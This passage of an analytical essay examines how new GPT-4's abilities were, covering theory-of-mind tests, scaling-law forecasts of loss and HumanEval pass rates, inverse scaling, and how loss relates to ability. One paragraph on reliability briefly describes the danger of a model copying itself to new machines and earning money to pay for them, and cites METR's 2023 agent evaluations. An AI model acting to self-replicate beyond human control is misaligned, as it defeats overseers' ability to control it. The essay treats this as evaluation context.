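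Kosinski replied that a few chosen failures don't show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail a story about a transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency. But he also made his test much stricter. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, he wrote three matching versions of each of the 40 false-belief stories in which the character's belief is true, for example because she looks inside the bag. He then added a copy of all four with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each of the eight stories had two questions, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model solved a task only if it got all 16 right.

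| Model | First test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 5% |
| davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model (November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% |

On the first test, GPT-4 was barely ahead of GPT-3.5. On the stricter one, GPT-4 solved about 75% of the tasks, roughly as many as a six-year-old, while GPT-3.5 solved about 20%. The scoring exaggerates this difference and makes it look like a new ability, because a task counts as solved only if all 16 answers are right. If the answers were independent, a model would need to get about 90% of them right to solve 20% of the tasks, and about 98% to solve 75%. Real errors cluster, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that GPT-3.5 usually gave the right answer and that GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes.

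Part of GPT-4's gain could come from training on similar questions. Kosinski used a version from June 2023, four months after Ullman published his changes. Kosinski says the models' training data predates September 2021, but Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that companies can keep updating a closed model with new test questions.

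In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests, including new questions written for the study. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest version of Meta's LLaMA 2 all did nearly perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony and understanding hints. GPT-3.5 did worse than people on irony and about as well as them on hints.

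GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did badly at recognizing a faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that the curtains in Jill's bedroom are horrible, just after Jill has bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time and GPT-3.5 nearly always. Both models could therefore infer what the speaker knew, though their answers to the original question hadn't shown it.

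Strachan and colleagues also gave models and people changed stories like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly, as Ullman had found, but the 757 people who took this test also failed half of the changes. This weakens the argument that a model has no theory of mind because it fails on small changes, since the same reasoning would imply that the people have none either.

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to whether "having" theory of mind means giving the answers people give or reaching them the way people do. They compare a model that scores well to a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether animals recognize themselves, but it doesn't recognize itself. The verdicts below cover only what models could do, not whether GPT-4 reasoned about minds as people do.

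Stories may also be too easy a test, because the model only reads about the characters and doesn't interact with them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play games against an opponent instead. In one game, the model is an employee who can work or shirk, and a program playing the employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-4.1, a relative of GPT-4 released more than two years later, earned 18.5 points on average, less than people did. When prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it earned 27.8, about the same as people. GPT-5 matched people in this game without that prompt and outperformed them at a form of rock-paper-scissors.

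### Verdicts

| Ability | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning | Better in degree | GPT-3 learned from examples in its prompt in 2020 |
| Writing programs | Better in degree | PaLM and GPT-3.5 wrote working programs on the first attempt, but less often |
| Written reasoning | Better in degree | PaLM and GPT-3.5 models solved most grade-school problems this way |
| Competition mathematics | Better in degree | Minerva did about as well with special training and voting, and OpenAI's general model of mid-2022 could already solve some of the problems |
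| Explaining jokes | Better in degree | PaLM explained original jokes in April 2022 |
| Understanding images | New in combination | Flamingo answered questions about pictures, but no image model could also program and do mathematics nearly as well as GPT-4 |
| Using tools | New in combination | WebGPT needed training and PaLM needed worked examples, while GPT-4 often needed only a description |
| Reading beliefs | Better in degree | GPT-3.5 models gave mostly correct answers but were easier to mislead |

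None of the eight abilities was new in kind. Tool use comes closest, because GPT-4 could use commands that someone had just invented. But using a tool from its description combines following written instructions, which InstructGPT had done, with operating tools from a prompt, which PaLM had done.

Whether GPT-4's mathematical ability was new in combination or differed only in degree depends on how the ability is defined. Only Minerva had solved half of the MATH test before, with special training and 64 answers per problem, so GPT-4's result was new in combination by that standard. But general models could already solve some competition problems, so if the ability is solving any at all, GPT-4 differed only in degree.

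GPT-4's unicorn drawing is harder to classify. Drawing in TikZ is programming, which Codex could do, but drawing an animal that people recognize is different from writing a function that passes its tests. Comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT can't settle whether an OpenAI code model from 2022 would have drawn a unicorn at least once in 100 attempts. The ability may have been new in kind, but nobody has shown that it was.

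Bubeck said that proving a theorem no human could prove would have been plainly new, but GPT-4 could not do it. He imagined a later model proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If no human could understand the concepts in that proof, he thought, the hypothesis would be proved, but perhaps not in the way that people had wanted.

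### Does reliability make the labels misleading?

Improvements in degree are often important. An ability that may be only a curiosity when it works half the time can change how people do their jobs when it works nearly every time. On this view, GPT-4 mattered because people could begin to rely on it, whether or not other systems had done the same things first.

Arithmetic supports the objection, because errors add up over a long task, as they did in the comparison of PaLM and GPT-4 on 20-step problems. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps n at which it succeeds half the time is

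n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

That length is between six and seven steps when p is 90%, and 34 steps when p is 98%. Kosinski's results implied these rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 respectively. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore makes the model useful on tasks about five times as long.

The two models differ only in their error rate at each step, but on a task of 100 steps the weaker model succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts and the stronger one about once in eight. Someone who gave each model 50 attempts would almost certainly see the weaker one fail every time and the stronger one succeed several times, and would reasonably call the ability new in kind.

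Whether an ability counts as new depends on how broadly one describes it. Models could already write programs before March 2023, but solving hard LeetCode problems with a general model has a better claim to being new, since GPT-3.5 solved none of 45 and GPT-4 solved three. The table describes abilities broadly, so more of them count as "better in degree". Broad descriptions suit the question of what an outsider could have known before GPT-4, because anyone who had seen Codex knew that machines could write programs and that their success rate might rise. They are much less useful for predicting what would happen to programmers once it did.

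The evidence is mixed on how far GPT-4 moved from unreliable to reliable. It could probably pass the bar exam, which GPT-3.5 failed by a wide margin, and on an exam with a pass mark a higher score can change the outcome. But GPT-4 still got a third of the HumanEval exercises wrong, and METR's estimates imply it was 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person about a minute or less. When the Microsoft researchers asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it said gate C2, but the right answer was B3. Bubeck said its answers were usually a very good first draft, but people could not yet use it for critical work. People had already been using GPT-3.5 for first drafts, so GPT-4 mostly gave them less to correct.

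Reliability matters least when a system can make many attempts and it is easy to tell which ones worked. An attacker trying to break into a computer system can run 100 programs and keep the one that works, so the best-of-100 scores from 2021 and 2022 were already the relevant measure of that danger, though Codex itself was poor at finding security flaws. Reliability matters most when a system has to act unchecked for a long time, as a model would if it were copying itself to new machines and earning money to pay for them. GPT-4's lower error rate was a step toward that danger, but the agents that METR built from GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 completed only the easiest of its 12 tasks.

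## What exactly did OpenAI predict from small training runs?

In its technical report, OpenAI describes using much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's loss on a sample of computer code and how often its programs would pass on most of the HumanEval exercises. Both forecasts used scaling laws, which the company's researchers had been fitting since 2020.

### Scaling laws from 2020 to 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of many models trained on web text, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss followed a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For training compute C, and a model of the best size for that compute, the law was

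L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant that comes from fitting the curve. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 0.89. That gain is small, but it stayed about the same across a hundred-millionfold range of compute. The shape of the network, such as its number of layers, made little difference.

A pure power law can't hold forever, because the loss would keep falling toward zero, and some text is impossible to predict, such as the name a novelist will give the next character. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to images, video and mathematics problems, and fitted a power law plus a constant. The constant is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels it was about 3.13, and models with a billion parameters were already close to it. The researchers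 could not yet estimate it for language, even with results from GPT-3.

Both papers also gave advice on using extra compute that turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, where it led by more than seven points. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter,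 a ratio that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as the rule of thumb, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

The error came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. Developers usually reduce the loss toward the end of a run by lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through runs. Those losses were higher than shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. A scaling law fitted to small runs predicts a large run well only if the developer trains both well and in the same way.

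### The loss forecast

For GPT-4, OpenAI used Henighan and colleagues' form of the law:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the irreducible loss. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to models trained by the same method as GPT-4 with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used no partial results from the run. Kaplan and colleagues had found that extending the early part of a training curve gives a rough forecast of the later loss, but forecasting without any of the curve was a harder test. OpenAI reports that its forecast was highly accurate. It supports this with a graph on which GPT-4 lies on the fitted line, but gives no figure for the error.

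OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which was not in GPT-4's training data, so the model could not have memorized it. The forecast didn't cover ordinary prose, but Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's losses on different kinds of text tend to fall together.

OpenAI made this forecast to check its training setup. A developer can train a small model many times with different settings and keep the best ones, but a model of GPT-4's size takes too much computing power for that, so its settings have to work the first time. If GPT-4's loss had come out well above the forecast, something in the software or the settings would probably have been working worse at large scale. The match showed that OpenAI could train very large models and still get the gains it had predicted from small ones, which the company described as a large focus of the project.

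### An invented example

OpenAI did not publish its values for a, b and c, so the numbers here are made up. Let a = 0.3, b = −0.1 and c = 0.6, with GPT-4's compute set to 1. The first three rows of the table are small runs the developer has already finished, and the last two are forecasts.

| Compute | Power law plus constant | Power law without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.49 | 2.38 |
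| 10⁻⁶ | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 10⁻² | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The developer can calculate the forecast from the drops in loss between runs. The loss falls by 0.70 over the first hundredfold increase in compute and by 0.44 over the second, which is 63% as much. If each drop is 63% of the one before, the next two are 0.28 and 0.18, and the full run ends with a loss of 0.90, allowing for rounding.

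The last column shows the predicted losses if the developer leaves out the constant and extends the line through the runs at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The forecast is then 0.77, which is too low. The developer can spot the mistake from the smallest run, where the line predicts a loss of 2.38 but the measured loss was 2.49.

An error of 0.13 is large on this curve, where lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.77 would take nearly 300 times GPT-4's compute. The forecast is also sensitive to noise. If the loss at 10⁻⁴ were measured 1% too high, the forecast for the full run would be about 0.95 instead of 0.90. This is probably why OpenAI forecast loss, which it found less noisy than other measures when compute varies. A real forecast would normally use more than three runs, so that a single bad measurement matters less.

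### How small were the small models?

OpenAI's graphs show each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, which the company kept secret. Outsiders can see that OpenAI forecast the loss of a model trained with at least 10,000 times the compute of the small ones, but they can't tell how much compute the small models used or use the curve to forecast their own models' loss.

A comparison with PaLM gives a rough idea of how small the models behind the loss forecast were. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) puts the training compute of the largest PaLM at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. If GPT-4 used the same amount, the largest model behind the forecast used at most 2.5 × 10²⁰, about as much as a one-billion-parameter PaLM tested in the same paper. If GPT-4 used ten times as much as PaLM, the limit would be close to the compute of the 1.3-billion-parameter version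 of GPT-3, which could barely add. OpenAI may therefore have forecast GPT-4's loss from models that were also barely able to add.

### The programming forecast

OpenAI gave a different reason for its second forecast. Knowing what a model will be able to do before training it, the company wrote, can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. It wanted a measure that is easier to interpret than loss, and chose the pass rate on HumanEval. The formula was

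−E[log p(C)] = αC⁻ᵏ,

where p(C) is the chance that a model trained with compute C solves an exercise in one attempt, E means the average over a group of exercises, and α and k are positive constants.

Suppose a model solves one of a group's two exercises 50% of the time and the other 12.5% of the time. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39. That corresponds to a pass rate of 25%, whereas the ordinary average of the two rates is 31%. The formula therefore gives more weight to exercises that a model rarely solves, and its result is not the same as a HumanEval score.

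If α were 0.36 and k were 0.15 (again invented numbers), this typical pass rate would be 2% for a model with 10⁻⁷ of GPT-4's compute, 13% at 10⁻⁵, 36% at 10⁻³ and 70% for GPT-4. Unlike the loss formula, this one has no constant term, so it implies that a model with enough compute would solve every exercise every time. That is reasonable for programming, where a correct answer exists, but not for predicting text.

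OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says it registered the forecast before training ended, using only information from before training began. It does not say where it registered the forecast, so outsiders cannot independently confirm the date.

The forecast left out the 15 hardest of the 164 exercises because very low pass rates are difficult to measure. If a small model solves an exercise once in 100,000 attempts, a researcher who runs 10,000 attempts will probably see no successes, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only exercises that every model used in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

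OpenAI sorted the other 149 exercises into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. It published a graph for only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI doesn't say how much worse or why. Some easy exercises may have unclear descriptions that cause even very large models to fail at a low rate, and a formula without a constant can't represent a failure rate that stops falling as models grow.

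OpenAI had no forecast for the 15 missing exercises, which small models almost never solved. This gap matters because a new ability would have been most likely to show up on those exercises. The forecast also applied only to groups of exercises, because performance on a single exercise sometimes gets worse with scale.

OpenAI has not disclosed its full method, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), so other researchers have had to develop their own. An early attempt, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), measured very low success rates by sampling a huge number of answers. It tested only models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. The researchers could fit curves to performance on tasks where ability seems to appear suddenly, but they wrote that they were still far from predicting that performance in advance.

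### What OpenAI did not forecast

OpenAI published no forecasts of how GPT-4 would do on any exam, including the bar exam, or on MMLU, grade-school mathematics, or image tasks. It wrote that it had predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance but that certain capabilities were still hard to predict. It gave the example of hindsight neglect, a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

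The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). In hindsight neglect, the model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was the right decision. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The right answer is no, because the bet loses $46.70 on average and David won by luck.

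The prompt first gives ten solved examples, which are all correct but misleading. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He loses, and the answer is no. In another, David has a 70% chance of winning $250 and a 30% chance of losing $5. He wins, and the answer is yes. In every example, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model could get them all right by looking at the result instead of the odds. This shortcut gives the wrong answer to the final question.

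Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got every question right. Extending the trend from the earlier models would have led to the prediction that GPT-4 would do even worse. Wei and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that small models can't do the task and so guess, while medium-sized models are good enough to pick up the shortcut and therefore do worse than guessing. They suggest that large models ignore the shortcut and weigh the odds.

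GPT-4 was not the first model to reverse the trend. Wei and colleagues had already found the same reversal in PaLM, as OpenAI noted in its report:

| PaLM parameters | Compute compared with the largest | Accuracy | Accuracy with an extra example showing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | About 1/10,000 | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 1/68 | 20.0% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | 1/9 | 44.8% | 90.8% |
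| 540 billion | 1 | 88.3% | 97.1% |

Guessing scores about 50%. A forecaster limited to models with at most 1/1,000 of the largest PaLM's compute, the same limit OpenAI used for HumanEval, would have had only the first row, which shows neither the fall nor the recovery. The result also depended on the prompt. In the last column, where the prompt included one more example with its reasoning written out, the 62-billion-parameter model got about nine in ten questions right.

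Knowing that some trends reverse was not enough to predict which ones would. PaLM kept getting worse with size on four of the 11 prize-winning tasks. GPT-4 did well on several others, but not on Memo Trap, which tests whether a model can avoid repeating a familiar phrase. One question asks for a quotation that starts with "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than random guessing and every GPT-3 model.

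Newer models still show such trends. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable language models make worse forecasts by one scoring rule, and that the trend does not reverse among the most advanced ones. The more capable models did better when the same answers were scored by another common rule.

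## Does a predictable loss tell you which abilities will appear?

In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models on one sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. OpenAI's 2023 forecast was also for its own code, but possibly for a different sample, so these figures show how far the loss fell without testing the forecast. With them, we can ask what someone who knew GPT-4's loss in advance would have known about the model.

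### What a drop of 0.08 means

GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, gave the actual next token a probability of about 37% on average (using the geometric mean). GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, gave it about 40%, which is about 8% higher in relative terms.

The difference compounds over a passage. For 100 tokens, GPT-4 assigned the whole text a probability e⁸, or about 3,000, times as high as GPT-3.5 did. Both probabilities are tiny, about 1 in 10⁴³ for GPT-3.5 and 3 in 10⁴⁰ for GPT-4, so neither model would ever write that exact passage unprompted. The ratio also doesn't mean GPT-4 was 3,000 times better at programming, because a programmer needs only a program that works, and many different texts would do.

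The average loss also doesn't show where the improvement came from. If GPT-4 gave every correct token 8% more probability than GPT-3.5 did, the average loss would fall by about 0.08, but GPT-4 might only be slightly better at guessing variable names and the wording of comments. Suppose instead that the two models were equally good on 19 tokens out of 20, and that on the remaining one, where the programmer chose the right operation, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of 10% and GPT-4 gave it 50%. The average loss would also fall by about 0.08, because ln 5 is 1.61 and a twentieth of that is 0.08, but GPT-4 would be a far better programmer.

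GPT-4's drop in loss was unusually large for its time. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record and found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4 came out about a year after GPT-3.5, so its drop of 0.08 was nearly four times the average yearly pace of that first period. Since February 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen by that much about every six months.

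Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further cut in loss takes a larger multiple of compute. The speed-up doesn't refute them, since they describe what more compute does when the training method stays the same. But it shows that forecasting loss several years ahead is much harder than forecasting the result of a run that a developer has already designed. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without such a chart, outsiders can't check whether the later models also fit a curve drawn from small ones, and the 2023 graph is still the best public evidence that OpenAI can forecast a large model's loss.

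### Where loss does forecast ability

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Raschka finds it striking how well loss still matches people's impressions of how good a model is in use. GPT-4 fits this view. Its drop in loss was unusually large, and it led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. Epoch AI puts the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months.

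Du and colleagues (2024) tested the link between loss and ability most directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data and tested them on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more training text. The same pattern held in two families of public models, LLaMA and Pythia. So if a developer can forecast a model's loss, and already knows how well models with that loss do on a task, it can forecast the model's score on that task.

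This works only if the models share the same training data, way of splitting text into tokens and basic design. A loss of 0.91 on OpenAI's code can't be compared with the losses that Du and colleagues used. OpenAI could have drawn such a curve for its own models, but outsiders could not have used it.

A forecaster can also extrapolate success on the task itself instead of loss. The 2023 study that measured very low pass rates was an early attempt at OpenAI's kind of forecast. It scored each model by the average number of tries it needs to succeed once. Suppose that four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, succeed once in 10,000 tries, once in 1,000, once in 100 and once in 10. An ordinary test with one try per question would show scores of about 0%, 0%, 1% and 10%, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. But the number of tries falls tenfold with each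 model, so the first three are enough to predict the fourth. Using this measure, the researchers predicted how well a 2.4-billion-parameter model would write programs before they trained it, with a deviation of 0.05%.

That accuracy is impressive, but the model was small, and even smaller models could sometimes do the task. The same study found other tasks where improvement did not follow the standard curve at all.

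### Abilities that a loss forecast misses

A year before GPT-4's release, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued in a paper on predictability and surprise in large models that a model's loss on a broad body of text falls smoothly as the model grows, while particular skills can appear abruptly. For example, versions of GPT-3 with up to about 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of three-digit addition problems right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the full model got 80%. The loss curve for those versions has no bend that could be used to predict where addition begins.

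OpenAI has since acknowledged the same limit. Pachocki writes that the company could not tell in advance from its loss levels which abilities would come with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made a stronger claim. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on the chart's vertical axis. That seems right for the whole range of abilities but a little too sweeping for programming, since OpenAI did forecast pass rates on most of the HumanEval exercises. However, it fitted those forecasts to small models' pass rates, not to the loss.

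Du and colleagues, whose results are the best evidence for the link, also found that models did no better than random guessing on some tasks until their loss fell below a threshold, even while they improved on other tasks. The threshold was the same for every such task they tested. A developer can find it only by training a model that crosses it. Before then, test scores can't distinguish a task that will become easy at the next loss level from one that will stay impossible for years, because every existing model is guessing on both. The researchers concluded that nobody can predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

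*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) makes the same distinction. Forecasts can be very accurate once existing models have risen above chance on a task and are improving smoothly, but forecasting is hard while every model is still at chance. For these harder tasks, the study proposes fine-tuning small models on the task. The more examples a model trains on, the smaller it can be and still succeed, and the researchers extend this relation to estimate how large a model would have to be to succeed from its prompt alone. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would succeed. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 spanned factors of 1,000 and 10,000 in compute.

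On multiple-choice tests, which include MMLU and large parts of the exams that made GPT-4 famous, accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. Suppose that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%. If the most tempting wrong answer falls from 25% to 20%, the model now picks the right one. If the wrong answer instead rises from 25% to 35%, as it might when the model gets better at ruling out implausible options, the model still gets the question wrong, despite the same gain on the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as a major reason why researchers forecast loss far better than test scores. To predict accuracy, they would also have to predict the probabilities of specific wrong answers.

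Researchers disagree about how real the sudden jumps are. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many abilities they called emergent. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes performance on such an ability as trivial over a range of compute, then rising sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the sharpness often comes from the scoring. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 90%, the share of five-digit answers that are entirely right rises from 8% to 59%. Some of GPT-4's gains fit this account. For example, it passed 75% of belief-reading tasks that required 16 correct answers each, while GPT-3.5 passed 20%. But Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the reply doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when. Li's objection matters more for GPT-4,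 because people judged it by whole programs and exams. To predict those results, a person who expected GPT-4 to make somewhat fewer errors per step would still have needed to know how many steps each task had and how often GPT-3.5 went wrong on them.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The models that followed GPT-4 provide a separate test. If loss determined ability, models with equal loss would be equally capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports a comparison that Kaplan made using OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

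| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scores close to the 126 that Epoch AI's own index gives the original GPT-4. The other two models with a loss of 0.90, o1 and o3, are reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. For comparison, the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on the public index was 13 points.

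Lower loss still helped GPT-4.5, which scored ten points above GPT-4o without being a reasoning model. But o1 and o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 despite having higher loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most.

GPT-5.2 is the most striking case because its loss nearly matched GPT-4's. GPT-4 failed a third of the short HumanEval coding exercises in 2023, while GPT-5.2 was a very capable programming assistant at the end of 2025. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 felt like "an inflection point", at which much harder coding problems suddenly came within reach. That is one person's impression, but he uses these models constantly, and it matches the index scores.

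How much of the progress since GPT-4 came from outside pretraining? Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve...*, estimated this for models whose parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss, adjusting for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted the equation

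index score = a + b × loss + c × release date.

The constant c, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, is estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of their progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) would have happened without any fall in loss. At 6.9 points a year, two years of better post-training and longer reasoning add about as many points to the index as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did.

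The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. But Ivanov says the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models, and it doesn't cover 2022, when developers had not yet begun training models to reason in this way. Post-training probably mattered less to GPT-4's abilities at release, since its base model did about as well as the finished one on multiple-choice exams.

Gains at a fixed loss are also uneven across tasks. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. Progress continued at the old pace on the fourth, which Epoch built from a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, possibly because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the abilities a model gains after pretraining depend on which tasks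 its developer chooses to train it for, and measuring the base model could not reveal that choice.

A model doesn't strictly need a low loss to be capable, either. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every Z in the test text, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its loss is infinite. Yet it could be arbitrarily capable at everything that doesn't require a Z.

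### How far to trust the loss record

All this relies on OpenAI's figures being comparable across models, and there are reasons to doubt that some of them are.

The main worry is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o used a newer one, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. Loss is an average per token, so spreading the same total penalty over fewer tokens gives a higher loss. If the newer tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. A newer model that scored 0.90 would then have improved by about 0.05 on GPT-4's scale, more than half the step from GPT-3.5.

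Some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 could therefore come from the change of tokenizer, though the 5% is an invented figure and OpenAI may have corrected for the change. This makes the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is stronger, because all three came after the change. Ivanov's estimate, which does correct for tokenizers, also supports the conclusion that ability can rise a good deal while loss stays the same. The drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 isn't affected, since both models used the old tokenizer.

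OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is a product of the measurements, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ord has also objected that the sample is all code, and that developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so the chart may exaggerate how much they have improved in general. Ivanov checked this by measuring open models' loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three sets of results agreed closely, and his estimate barely changed. That is reassuring for the overall trend, but GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 on ordinary prose could easily be larger or smaller than 0.08.

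### From a predicted loss to unsurprising abilities

One argument for being unimpressed by GPT-4 is that none of its abilities should have surprised anyone, because OpenAI predicted its loss before it finished training and loss measures how good a model is.

Loss was predictable in the run that OpenAI described, and it is reasonable to expect a model trained in a similar way, but with a much lower loss, to be better overall. Anyone at OpenAI who believed the forecast in 2022 had good reason to expect GPT-4 to beat GPT-3.5 on most tests, and it did.

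A predictable loss can tell you that a model will be better overall, but not which abilities it will have. On grade-school mathematics and most of the HumanEval exercises, earlier models already scored well above zero, so a forecaster could extend the curve. On the 15 hardest HumanEval exercises, and on hard LeetCode problems, where GPT-3.5 solved none of 45, there was almost no trend to extend. On hindsight neglect, the trend across OpenAI's earlier models pointed in the wrong direction. Nobody had scores for using a tool that a person had just invented and described in the prompt. The forecast of GPT-4's loss was compatible with success or failure on each of these tasks.

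The loss forecast is therefore a poor reason to find GPT-4's abilities unsurprising, and the earlier systems are a much better one. Codex could write programs, Minerva could solve competition problems, PaLM could explain jokes and Flamingo could answer questions about pictures, so a person who had read about them could reasonably expect the next large model to do these things more reliably. A scaling law could strengthen that expectation by suggesting that the next model would be better, but the expectation didn't depend on one. Neither the earlier systems nor a scaling law was enough to predict when a model would be able to do a particular job or how often it would make mistakes.

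## Who was surprised, and should GPT-4 have changed anyone's mind?

Forecasts written before GPT-4 are better evidence of how surprising it was than claims made in hindsight. Several groups made such forecasts in 2021 and 2022.

### A contest in 2021

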